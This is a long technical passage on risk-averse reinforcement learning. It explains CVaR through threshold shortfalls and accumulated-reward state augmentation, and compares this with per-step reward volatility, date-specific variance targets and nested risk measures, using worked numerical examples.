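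A better defence of CVaR is that it obeys a different version of independence. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) covers a family of measures that includes CVaR and traces the alternative axiom to work by Yaari and Schmeidler in the 1980s. This axiom mixes amounts of money instead of probabilities, and applies only when the returns rise and fall together. Suppose the agent puts half its money into either the sure 3 or the gamble, and the other half into an asset that pays 100 when the gamble wins and 0 when it loses. The total is 1.5 or 51.5 with the sure option, and 0 or 60 with the gamble. The CVaRs at 50% are 1.5 and 0, so the sure option still ranks higher. Someone who finds mixing amounts more relevant than mixing probabilities can accept CVaR without being inconsistent.

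Which axiom matters more depends on what the designer is responsible for. For one farmer deciding how to treat one field after a failed sale, the argument from the coin is persuasive, because the money from the sale is no longer available. An insurer covering a thousand such farms may instead care about the average result of the worst-off half. If about 500 farms win the prize of 100, the other farms are the worst-off half, and they average about 10 if they gamble and 3 if they don't. If there is no prize and every farm gambles, the worst-off half is the roughly 500 farms that end at 0. The insurer therefore has a good reason to let the prize affect the choice.

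## How does showing the agent its accumulated reward make a redefined reward work?

No reward can rank every policy as CVaR does, but a designer usually needs only the best policy. A reward can lead an agent to that policy if the agent can see how much it has earned so far. The designer penalises the agent only for ending below a target total return, though the right target is hard to find.

### CVaR as a shortfall below a threshold

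The method rests on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Pick a threshold η. An episode's shortfall, written (η − G)₊, is η − G if the return G is below η, and zero otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\eta \Big( \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - G)_+\big] \Big).$$

To see why, let c be the CVaR, the average return in the worst α share of episodes. An episode's shortfall is at least η − G, so the average shortfall within that share is at least η − c. Shortfalls in the other episodes are never negative, so the expected shortfall over all episodes is at least α(η − c). The expression in brackets is therefore at most η − (η − c) = c for any threshold η. It equals c when η is the value-at-risk, because then every return in the worst share is at or below η and every other return is at or above it.

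The farmer who sprays lightly has two seasons below zero, at −30 and −10, and the next worst is 0. With a threshold of 0, the shortfalls are 30 and 10, which average 4 over the ten seasons, so at α = 20% the formula gives 0 − 4/0.2 = −20, which is the CVaR. Thresholds of 5 and −20 give lower values, −24.5 and −25. The formula also works when α doesn't correspond to a whole number of seasons. At α = 15%, or one and a half seasons out of ten, a threshold of −10 gives the CVaR of −23.3 without any need to split a season.

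Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, use the formula to split the search for a CVaR-optimal policy into two nested problems:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_\pi) = \max_\eta \Big( \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - G_\pi)_+\big] \Big).$$

For a fixed η, the inner problem is to maximise the expected value of the concave utility U(x) = −(η − x)₊. This objective satisfies the independence axiom, so a reward that depends on enough of the history can express it.

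Suppose the threshold η maximises the right-hand side. Any policy that minimises the expected shortfall below η is then CVaR-optimal. By the formula, its CVaR is at least the value in brackets, which is the highest CVaR any policy can reach.

In the two-step example, where a first reward of 0 or 10 comes before a choice between a safe 2 and a gamble on −4 or +10, the right threshold at α = 20% is 12:

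| Policy | Expected shortfall below 12 | 12 − shortfall/0.2 | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble only after 0 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always safe | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Always gamble | 3.6 | −6.0 | 3.5 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 3.7 | −6.5 | 4.0 |

A threshold of 12 ranks the best policy first but reverses the order of the two worst. Both of those have a value-at-risk of 6, so the threshold is wrong for them and their scores are only lower bounds on their CVaR. Because the method doesn't order all policies correctly, it is consistent with the proof that no reward can reproduce CVaR's policy ordering. For the same reason, an agent still far from the optimum can improve its score while its CVaR falls.

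### Searching for the threshold

The right threshold is the value-at-risk of the best policy, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The threshold also depends on parts of the environment that the agent may never reach.

In the example of the coin that pays a prize on heads, the agent chooses on tails between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 20. At α = 50%, the gamble becomes the better choice when the prize exceeds 6. With a threshold η between 3 and 20, the sure 3 leaves a shortfall of η − 3 and the gamble leaves η/2 on average, so the agent should gamble if η is above 6. A prize of 5 makes any threshold from 3 to 5 optimal, so the agent takes the sure 3. A prize of 7 makes 7 the optimal threshold, so it gambles. The threshold gives the agent information about the prize that its own history lacks.

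A designer therefore has to try several thresholds, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for each, and keep the threshold that scores highest. In the two-step example, the search looks like this:

| Threshold | Policy with the smallest expected shortfall | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Always safe | 4.5 |
| 10 | Gamble only after 0 | 6.5 |
| 12 | Gamble only after 0 | 7.5 |
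| 14 | Gamble only after 0 | −0.5 |
| 20 | Always gamble | −20.0 |

Every threshold η between 8 and 18 leads to the best policy here, so a rough search would be enough. If η is so high that it exceeds every possible return, the agent ignores risk, because the shortfall is then η − G in every episode and minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the mean return.

### What the agent has to see

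With a threshold of 12, the agent's best choice in the second state depends on the first reward. After a 0, gambling gives a total of −4 or 10, with shortfalls of 16 and 2, which average 9. Playing safe gives a total of 2, with a shortfall of 10, so the agent should gamble. After a 10, gambling has an average shortfall of 3 and playing safe has none, so the agent should play safe. The best policy's expected shortfall is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, and its CVaR is 12 − 0.9/0.2 = 7.5.

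An agent that sees only the ordinary state can't make this distinction. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott proposed adding one number to the state, a running record of accumulated reward. Kreps had outlined a similar idea for undiscounted problems in 1977. It is convenient to record the amount y that the agent still needs to reach the threshold. This amount starts at η and decreases by each reward. If it is negative, the agent has a surplus.

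The ordinary state and y together form the augmented state, which contains everything the agent needs for a given threshold. Two farmers with the same pests, the same weather and the same amount still to earn face the same possible shortfalls, even if their seasons have gone differently so far. The agent also has much less to track than if it remembered its full history, since the fund with about 10^75 possible histories in a year has only 501 possible running totals.

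With discounting, the agent has to restate the amount in the next step's units:

$$y_{t+1} = \frac{y_t - r_t}{\gamma}.$$

If γ = 0.9, an agent that is 2 short of its threshold today needs 2/0.9, or about 2.22, tomorrow, because tomorrow's reward is multiplied by 0.9. When episodes are endless, rescaling the shortfall this way means the agent doesn't also have to track the date.

In the augmented problem, some deterministic stationary policy minimises the expected shortfall, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. This meets the earlier condition for a reward on states and actions to make the mean-optimal policy match that policy. To write the reward, the designer no longer has to know the best policy, only a threshold.

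### Paying for changes in the shortfall

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives no reward until the episode ends, when it receives a penalty equal to its shortfall. This makes learning difficult, because the agent can't easily tell which of many actions caused the penalty. If the episode never ends, the agent never receives any feedback.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe an alternative that works for any utility U of the total reward G. If the agent has earned x so far and receives r, the new reward is U(x + r) − U(x). Over an episode, these rewards sum to U(G) − U(0) because the intermediate terms cancel. The farmer's harvest reward under the square-root utility worked in the same way, but it relied on a tree of separate states to reveal past earnings. Chávez and Li use only the running total, and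 prove that an optimal policy needs no other information about the past and needn't randomise.

Muni and colleagues apply the same idea to CVaR in endless, discounted episodes. The new reward is the amount by which a step reduces the shortfall:

$$\tilde r_t = (y_t)_+ - (y_t - r_t)_+.$$

Reward counts in full up to the agent's threshold, and any surplus above it earns nothing. But the accumulated reward shown to the agent still includes the surplus, so the agent can use it to offset a later loss.

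With η = 12, the first step of the two-step example pays 0 or 10, as it did before. The second step pays:

| First reward | Still needed | Choice | Original reward | New reward | Average new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 12 | Gamble | −4 or 10 | −4 or 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | Gamble | −4 or 10 | −4 or 2 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards gambles after 0 and plays safe after 10, which is the CVaR-optimal policy. Its expected new return is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.1. Since it started with a shortfall of 12, the expected remaining shortfall is 12 − 11.1 = 0.9, as before.

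Only one number in the table differs from the original rewards. Winning the gamble after a good start earns a reward of 2 instead of 10, because the agent needs only 2 more. The popular shortcut produces caution by making losses count for more, whereas this method leaves losses unchanged and makes gains the agent doesn't need count for less. No fixed function u could do this, because it would have to map the same win of 10 to 10 after a bad start and to 2 after a good one.

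The farmer's spring expense is no longer a problem either. With a threshold of 2, the agent gets a reward of −4 for spending 4 and then 6 for the harvest, for a total of 2. Skipping the pesticide gives a total of only 1, so the agent buys it.

Muni and colleagues work through a discounted case with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0. The original rewards are 1, −3 and 1, followed by zeros forever. The first reward is all surplus, so the new reward is 0, and the surplus is worth 2 in the next step's units. The loss of 3 uses up that surplus and leaves the agent 1 short, so the new reward is −1. The final reward of 1 only reduces the shortfall, so the new reward is also 1. The new rewards and the original rewards have the same discounted sum, −0.25, which is a shortfall of 0.25. Under Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent would receive zero at every step.

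### Why the calculation now finds the right answer

The change also repairs a defect in the backward calculation. With the new reward, the best achievable value from an augmented state satisfies

$$v(s,y) = \max_a \Big( \tilde r(s,y,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; v\Big(s', \frac{y - r(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big) \Big).$$

A standard way to solve such an equation is to guess v, compute the right-hand side from that guess, and repeat with the result. Muni and colleagues prove that this operation is a contraction, meaning that each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, from any bounded starting guess. With γ = 0.9, 22 passes reduce the error to a tenth of its original size. They also prove that the equation has only one bounded solution, the correct one.

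If the agent receives no reward before the end, the r̃ term is missing and the right-hand side only discounts the next value. A value of zero everywhere then satisfies the equation, and every bounded guess shrinks towards it. The correct values are unbounded, because they are the negatives of expected shortfalls, which grow without limit as the threshold rises. Bäuerle and Ott avoided the false solution by restricting the calculation to a special class of unbounded functions. Muni and colleagues object that it is unclear how to keep a learning algorithm, or a function approximator such as a neural network, inside that class. They instead use values that measure the reduction in the shortfall, which is bounded by the largest possible return.

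The same theorem limits the range of y. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, every return lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). When y is above this range, every return falls short of it, so the agent maximises the mean. When y is below the range, no return falls short, so every action is equally good. The agent therefore needs to distinguish values of y only within the range, which answers the common complaint that the method needs a continuous record with no upper or lower limit.

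An algorithm still has to round y to a grid. For rewards that are never positive, Muni and colleagues prove that with a grid spacing of Δ and y rounded in the cautious direction, the resulting policy's CVaR is within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the best possible. (The result can be adapted to rewards that are never negative.) At γ = 0.9 and α = 5%, this is 180 times the grid spacing, so a guarantee to within 1 unit of return requires steps of about 0.006. The guarantee is a worst case, but it shows how quickly long horizons and rare tails raise the cost.

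An algorithm can reduce the extra work of tracking y because the agent's action and the environment determine the reward, and y then follows by arithmetic. After observing a single transition, the algorithm can work out what would have happened at every other value of y and update its estimates for all of them at once. Muni and colleagues use this in a version of Q-learning that learns the best behaviour for every threshold in a single run. Choosing a CVaR level afterwards only requires a search over starting thresholds.

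### Reusing an ordinary learning algorithm

An earlier method leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the data it receives. Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization*, alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the threshold. Translated from their costs to returns, each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of episodes.
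2. Set η to the value-at-risk of the returns in the batch.
3. Add the accumulated reward and the discount reached so far to every recorded state, and replace the rewards with a single penalty for the shortfall at the end.
4. Give the altered episodes to any algorithm that maximises expected return, and let it update the policy.

The designer doesn't need a model of the environment or a new algorithm. The method requires episodes of limited length, and it is guaranteed to find only a local optimum, where changing just the policy or just the threshold can't improve the result.

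The two-step example has such a trap. Suppose the agent currently gambles only after a first reward of 10, a policy with a CVaR of 4.0. Its value-at-risk is 6, so η becomes 6. After a first reward of 10, gambling gives a total of 6 or 20. Neither is below 6, so the agent has no reason to stop gambling. After a first reward of 0, playing safe is better at this threshold, so the policy and the threshold both stay the same. If the agent broke the tie by playing safe, its value-at-risk would rise to 12, and in the next round it would find the policy with a CVaR of 7.5. Trying a grid of thresholds from the start avoids the trap but requires solving more problems.

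Bisi and colleagues use the same reduction for other objectives. For the mean minus λ times the variance, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 + 2\lambda\eta)\,G - \lambda G^2\big] - \lambda\eta^2,$$

and the best η for a given policy is its mean return. Like CVaR, this objective violates independence, but for a fixed η it becomes an ordinary quadratic utility, which an agent with a record of its earnings can optimise. A plain utility of the total, including the exponential, has no η to search for.

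### What else a record of earnings makes possible

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls the record of accumulated reward "stock" (−y in the notation here) and examines which objectives an agent can optimise when its state includes the stock. For a fixed number of steps without discounting, these include every expected utility of the return. Without the stock, the only expected utilities the agent can optimise are the linear and exponential ones.

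The paper also shows how a designer can turn such problems into maximising an expected return, with a reward that depends on the stock. However, the paper's method keeps the whole distribution of returns for each augmented state, whereas ordinary dynamic programming keeps only an average. The paper shows that the distributional method can optimise some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming cannot, even with the stock.

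Even if an agent keeps the whole distribution of returns, it can't maximise CVaR directly. The method requires that if one set of returns is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is still at least as good when the starting point is chosen at random. CVaR violates this condition, as the example of the coin with the prize of 100 showed. The agent has to minimise the shortfall instead, with the threshold as its starting stock.

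Discounting also requires that multiplying every return by γ not change which policy is better, because the stock is always in the current step's units. The shortfall meets this requirement, since scaling both the return and the threshold by γ scales the gap between them by γ. Exponential utility doesn't, because the agent would have to become less cautious over time and the stock doesn't show the time step. Bisi and colleagues solve this by recording the accumulated discount as a second number. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lets the policy depend on the time step, so its method can handle exponential utility, the trade-off between mean and variance, and non-exponential discounting, as long as the number of steps is fixed and known.

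In endless episodes, the calculation can go wrong if the objective jumps as the return changes. For example, an agent might want the highest probability of a positive return and be able to collect a reward of 1 at any time or wait. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, because the reward is still positive after discounting. An agent that checks only one step ahead may therefore wait forever and earn nothing. This failure can't occur with the shortfall, which has no jumps because a small change in the return changes it by at most the same amount.

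### Why tracking the risk level fails

Accumulated reward can take many values, so researchers looked for a quantity with a smaller range that the agent could track instead. A popular candidate was the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. This approach splits the worst α share of episodes among the possible next states, then applies CVaR in each state at an adjusted level. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2015, and several later papers built on it.

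*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that a dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR can fail with only one decision. An episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability. B pays 10. In A, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. At α = 50%, the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

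Now let ζ be the fraction of the worst half that comes from A. For these probabilities, the adjusted level in A is also ζ, and the value of a split is ζ times the CVaR of A's reward at level ζ, plus 10 × (1 − ζ):

| Fraction from A | Sure 0 | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest over all fractions | 0 | −14 | 4 |

For a fixed policy, the lowest value over all splits is the true CVaR, so the decomposition works for evaluation. But the algorithm picks the better action separately for each split and then takes the lowest value. The result is 4, which no policy can achieve. The two actions tie at that split, and an agent that breaks the tie by gambling gets a CVaR of −14.

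A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the mistake is in the order of operations. The agent has to choose an action before the worst half of its episodes is determined, but the algorithm reverses this order by swapping a maximum over policies with a minimum over splits, which can change the result. The threshold method swaps two maxima, one over policies and one over η, which is always valid. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect methods that record accumulated reward. They also show that tracking the risk level does work for value-at-risk.

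Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the error by comparing the weights that the step-by-step calculation assigns to bad outcomes with those in the true CVaR. The two sets of weights can be inconsistent, in which case the calculation overestimates the policy's CVaR and so understates its risk.

They also construct an environment in which no single policy based on the state and the current risk level is optimal for every initial level, so they recommend training a separate policy for each initial level. That advice doesn't apply to the threshold method, because one set of values covers every threshold. To optimize a different CVaR level, the agent starts with a different y.

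### When only one reward ever arrives

Some agents don't need a record of their accumulated reward. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) studies problems in which the agent watches a process it can't influence, decides when to stop, and receives its only reward when it stops. One example is deciding when to exercise a financial option. A farmer who checks the price of grain each week and decides whether to sell the stored crop is in a similar position.

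Until the farmer sells, the amount still needed is always η, so a running record would never change. Jeong and Hong prove that some CVaR-optimal stopping rule depends only on the current state and the date, even when the agent could use the whole history.

The redefined reward is the sale price capped at η. Maximising its expected value is the same as minimising the mean shortfall below η, since min(R, η) = η − (η − R)₊. If prices and η are never negative, this is a per-step transform, because a week of waiting still has a reward of 0. Suppose the grain sells for 10 now, or for 4 or 20 with equal chance next week. Waiting has the higher mean, 12 against 10, but at α = 50% its CVaR is 4, against 10 for selling now. With prices capped at 10, waiting averages only 7, so the agent sells now.

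The cap still has to be found by search, because it is the value-at-risk of the best selling rule and depends on how prices behave. The exception still holds if the farmer pays a fixed weekly storage fee, because the date determines how much the farmer has paid. But if the fee depends on each week's weather, two farmers can face the same price in the same week after paying different amounts, so each again needs to know the running total.

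## Should risk be measured on the total return at all?

CVaR of the total return treats a year that swings wildly and ends at 0 as equal to a year in which nothing happens. Some users have good reason to distinguish the two. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) points out that a long-term investor may care only about the profit at the end of the year, but most other investors have to answer for interim results, and an investment bank has to monitor its positions daily. Cacciamani and colleagues, all at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, add that the timing of profits and losses matters for financing and budgeting.

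Hedging is probably the clearest case where the total return can hide risk. A bank that has sold an option trades the underlying shares so that gains on one position offset losses on the other. If the hedge works, the combined position gains or loses almost nothing each day. A large loss in March and an equal gain in October would mean that the hedge had failed twice, even though they would cancel out in the total.

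Cacciamani and colleagues also object that measuring risk on the total generally delays all feedback to the last step. For CVaR, Muni and colleagues largely avoid this problem by rewarding the agent for reducing the shortfall, but this doesn't make the agent sensitive to timing.

A designer can sometimes make the total return reflect the timing of losses. If a loss in March forces the bank to borrow, the designer can subtract the interest from the reward. This is harder when the loss worries a regulator or leads a manager to close the trading desk, because nobody knows how large the penalty should be. The argument for measuring risk at each step is most convincing in those cases.

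### Reward volatility

Bisi and colleagues measure risk by the variance of a single step's reward. They pool the rewards from all steps into one distribution, in which each state and action has a weight equal to its discounted visit frequency, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. If J is the average reward in this pool, the reward volatility is

$$\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - J)^2\big],$$

and the agent maximises J − λν², where λ sets the degree of caution.

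In Bisi and colleagues' example, nothing is random. One plan repeatedly loses 1 and earns it back at the next step, and another does the same with 10. Both have a discounted total of 0, but the second has 100 times the reward volatility. If the second plan's total were even slightly higher, an agent that penalised the variance of the total would choose it. They regard this as a failure to account for short-term risk.

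They also prove a link to the variance of the discounted return:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Low reward volatility therefore guarantees a low variance of the return. The reverse doesn't hold, as the two plans show.

The bound allows for the worst case, in which all steps are good or bad together. If a fund earns +1 or −1 on a coin toss every day forever and γ = 0.99, the bound on the return's standard deviation is 100. The fund reaches this bound if the first toss decides every day's reward. With a new toss each day, the standard deviation is only about 7.1, so the bound on the variance is 199 times the true variance.

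A loose bound can still be a useful guarantee, but it is a poor guide for choosing between policies. Suppose the one-toss fund in the 250-day example halves its stakes. Its daily variance falls to 0.25, while the paired fund's is 1. An agent that minimises reward volatility therefore picks the one-toss fund, even though that fund ends the year at +125 or −125 and the paired fund always ends at 0.

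### A modified reward that changes with the policy

Reward volatility is appealing because it leaves out the covariances between steps, which make the variance of the total return hard to optimise. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a stand-in for that variance. They acknowledge that the policy with the lowest per-step variance need not have the lowest variance of the total, but argue that it is much easier to find.

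One obstacle remains, because the penalty (r − J)² depends on the average reward of the policy that the agent is still changing. Zhang and colleagues get around this with the identity

$$J^2 = \max_y\,(2yJ - y^2),$$

in which the best y is J itself. The problem then splits into two steps that the agent repeats. It measures the average reward of its current policy and sets y to that number, then trains with any standard algorithm on the modified reward

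$$\hat r = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda y r.$$

If each training step finds the best policy for the current y, the objective J − λν² never gets worse from one round to the next.

Suppose that at every step an agent can take either a steady payment of 1 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 3, with λ = 0.5. It starts by gambling, so y = 1.5 and the modified reward is 2.5r − 0.5r². The steady payment is then worth 2 and the gamble averages 1.5, so the agent switches to the steady payment. That lowers y to 1 and changes the modified reward to 2r − 0.5r², which reduces the value of a payment of 3 from 3 to 1.5. The steady payment is now worth 1.5 and the gamble averages 0.75, so the agent keeps taking the steady payment.

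For any fixed y, this is a per-step transform. Such transforms fail for risk in the total return, but this one works because the variance it targets is itself a per-step quantity. If the designer knew the best policy's average reward, a single fixed transform would be enough, but finding that average usually requires knowing the best policy. *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Bisi, 2022) makes a similar point about rewards that encode risk aversion in general.

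### Why a cautious agent may give up

The example also shows a flaw in using variance, which counts unusually good rewards as risk. With y = 1, a payment of 4 has a modified reward of 2 × 4 − 0.5 × 16 = 0, the same as no payment. A sufficiently risk-averse agent may therefore prefer a reliably bad outcome.

Bonetti (2022), in *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a robot gardener to illustrate a problem with penalising reward volatility. The robot can go to a hedge quickly, go there slowly, or drive straight onto the grass, where it might hit people. Driving onto the grass ends the task with the lowest possible reward every time. Because that reward hardly varies, an agent that penalises volatility heavily enough chooses to drive onto the grass.

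Bonetti proposes two replacements: the CVaR of the pooled rewards, and the mean reward minus λ times the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of a reward from the mean). CVaR never favours the grass, and neither does the second measure if λ is at most 0.5. With λ in that range, both measures are coherent, so, among other things, a policy cannot score worse by having a higher reward in every outcome.

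For a pooled reward R, Bonetti proves that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \ge \frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}(G) \le \frac{\mathrm{MAD}(R)}{1-\gamma},$$

where MAD is the mean absolute deviation. Per-step CVaR thus puts a floor under the CVaR of the return, and per-step deviation puts a ceiling on the deviation of the return. Bisi and Restelli (2023), in *Risk-averse optimization of reward-based coherent risk measures*, present both measures as proxies for the return-based versions on these grounds.

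Bonetti's abstract goes further and claims that increasing the per-step measure also increases the return-based one. That doesn't follow, because raising a lower bound on a quantity need not raise the quantity itself. Over a fixed number of undiscounted steps, the lower bound is the number of steps times the per-step CVaR. At α = 5%, the paired fund has a per-step CVaR of −1 and a lower bound of −250, while the half-stakes one-toss fund has −0.5 and −125. Moving from the paired fund to the half-stakes fund therefore raises the lower bound by 125 but lowers the CVaR of the year's return from 0 to −125.

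Per-step CVaR also leads to a modified reward that the agent recomputes as it learns. It is the threshold formula applied to each reward instead of the total:

$$\hat r = \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta - r)_+,$$

where η is now the value-at-risk of the pooled rewards. The agent needs no record of its earnings. But that convenience has a cost. In the two-step example, no measure of the pooled rewards can tell gambling only after a 0 from gambling at random 10% of the time, although the CVaRs of the total are 7.5 and 5.7.

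### A target for each date

Pooling all the steps also means that a plan counts as safe only if it pays evenly. A plan that pays 10 and then −8 ranks below one that pays 0.5 twice once λ exceeds about 0.006, even though all four payments are certain and the first plan earns more. Cacciamani and colleagues think this is wrong because a completely deterministic series of rewards isn't risky in any financially meaningful sense, however much the rewards vary. They think the preference for even payments suits hedging only because a good hedge happens to produce them.

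They therefore compare each reward with the expected reward for its own date. Their *time-inhomogeneous* volatility is

$$\varsigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{i-1}(r_i - \bar r_i)^2\Big],$$

where N is the number of steps and r̄ᵢ is the policy's average reward at step i among episodes that get that far. The agent maximises the expected return minus β times this sum. A certain 10 followed by a certain −8 now has no penalty, so that plan ranks first again, and so does the farmer's spring expense.

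In their simplest example, the agent picks a number a, which is both the mean and the standard deviation of the first reward. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the total is always 1 and a measure of the total cannot distinguish between values of a. Under reward volatility, the agent picks a = 0.25, a compromise between reducing randomness and making the two average rewards equal. Under the new measure, it picks a = 0, so the first reward is always 0 and the second is always 1.

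The difference matters when a trader has to sell a large holding. Selling pushes the price down, which reduces the value of the unsold shares, so most of a sensible plan's losses may come early. Cacciamani and colleagues simulated the sale of a million shares over five days. With ordinary reward volatility, the agent never sold everything at once, however risk-averse it was, because that would have concentrated the loss in one day. With separate targets, its plans shifted from equal daily sales to an immediate sale as its risk aversion rose. This shift matches the classic model of the problem and is good evidence that the new measure suits this kind of task better.

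No single fixed transform reproduces the new objective, because each date needs its own target and the targets depend on the policy. But if the designer fixes all the targets, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a different transform for each date. The designer can then search over the targets, much as the threshold method searches over η.

When every episode has the same length, the variance of the return is at most ς² times the sum of the discount factors. For the three original funds, ς² is 250, so the variance can be at most 250 × 250 = 62,500, and only the one-toss fund reaches this limit. When the length is random, there is no such bound. A machine that earns 1 a day and is equally likely to last 10 days or 200 has zero volatility because every reward equals its target, but its total is either 10 or 200.

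Random episode lengths caused trouble in another test, in which an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal. It gained 35 for reaching the goal, lost 1 per step and lost 35 for hitting an obstacle. Noise replaced 8% of its moves with random ones. At moderate risk aversion, the agent took a risky corridor between the obstacles and then made two pointless moves before entering the goal. Because noise often delays arrival, the expected reward at the fourth step is low, and an early 35 counts as a large deviation. By the sixth step most episodes have reached the goal, so a 35 deviates less from the target. Cacciamani and colleagues tried penalizing windfalls less, but some of the pointless moves remained. They expect such windfalls to be uncommon in finance.

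### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure takes account of the whole future, but applies risk aversion again at every stage. For three rewards, its value is

$$r_0 + \gamma\,\rho\big(r_1 + \gamma\,\rho(r_2)\big),$$

where ρ is a one-step risk measure such as CVaR, calculated from what the agent knows at that stage. The agent values the last stage, treats that value as if it were a certain payment, and works backwards. The standard recursion changes only in that ρ replaces the average:

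$$v_t(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{s,a}\big(v_{t+1}(s')\big)\Big).$$

Delage traces these equations to work by Ruszczyński in 2010 and several later papers. Porteus's recursion for exponential utility has the same form. When episodes never end and rewards are discounted, some stationary policy is optimal, so the agent doesn't need a threshold or a record of the rewards it has collected.

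*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) treats nested and static risk measures as separate modelling choices. A static measure may let the agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole episode stays under control, which may be unacceptable where safety is critical. A nested measure controls risk at every step, but can be too conservative.

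The three original funds show how conservative it can be. At α = 5%:

| Fund | Floor from per-step CVaR | Nested CVaR | CVaR of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | −250 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | −250 | −250 | −32.6 |
| One-toss | −250 | −250 | −250 |

Under nested CVaR, the paired fund correctly counts as safe, because the second day's return in each pair is already known when that day arrives. For the independent fund, however, nested CVaR is calculated as if every day brought a loss, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^75. Even if the fund paid an extra 0.9 a day, its nested CVaR would be −25 and the agent would hold cash, although the CVaR of the year's total return would be about +192.

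Delage objects that nested risk measures can be hard to interpret. A client can understand the average of the worst 5% of years. Applying a 20% CVaR at each of ten stages means averaging over the worst fifth of the worst fifth, and so on, down to roughly one episode in ten million, a level that probably no one would choose deliberately.

Nested CVaR also depends on when information arrives. If the independent fund tossed all 250 coins on the first morning and paid out the total, the distribution of annual returns would not change, but the nested CVaR would rise from −250 to −32.6. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2025) lists this as a basic difference between the two measures, since static CVaR depends only on the distribution of the return.

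Nested CVaR can be less cautious than the CVaR of the total return. Suppose that by midsummer, half of all seasons are certain to lose 25, while the rest have a 10% chance of losing 100 and otherwise end at 0. At α = 50%, the CVaR of the season's total return is −32.5, because the worst half of outcomes includes every loss of 100. The nested version values the uncertain branch at −20 and the other at −25, then keeps only the worse branch, giving −25. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that nesting is more cautious, though Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian worked out conditions under which one kind of measure always dominates the other.

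Nesting also doesn't help a user who cares about timing. In the example where the total is always 1, a nested risk measure gives the same value for every choice of a, just as any measure of the total does.

### The plan that an agent would abandon

The main argument for nesting is that static CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan can be optimal at the start and stop being optimal by the same criterion later. In the two-step example, the best plan at α = 20% is to gamble after a first reward of 0 and play safe after a 10. Now suppose the first reward is 0, and the agent calculates the CVaR of its total again from there:

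| Choice after a first reward of 0 | CVaR calculated after the 0 | CVaR calculated at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 7.0 |
| Gamble | −4 | 7.5 |

An agent that recalculates its CVaR partway through plays safe even after a reward of 10, so its CVaR from the start is 7.0 instead of 7.5.

The original plan is in effect risk-neutral after a 0, because every episode with a 0 already belongs to the worst 20%. Recalculating makes the agent cautious again by singling out the worst 20% of those episodes.

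The abandoned plan can resemble that of a trader who takes bigger risks after a bad quarter. Many supervisors would want to stop that trader, even if a calculation in January had supported the plan.

One reply to time inconsistency is to commit to the original plan. Cacciamani and colleagues argue that the start deserves special treatment because that is when people make plans and set budgets. Commitment is also easier for a program than for a person, since the designer can train the policy once and leave it alone. But the designer can then no longer justify each action by the CVaR of the remaining return. The starting date also matters, since two agents with the same holdings and prospects may act differently because one began its year in January and the other in July. Switching to per-step measures doesn't avoid time inconsistency, because mean-volatility and Bonetti's measure based on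 absolute deviation are time-inconsistent too.

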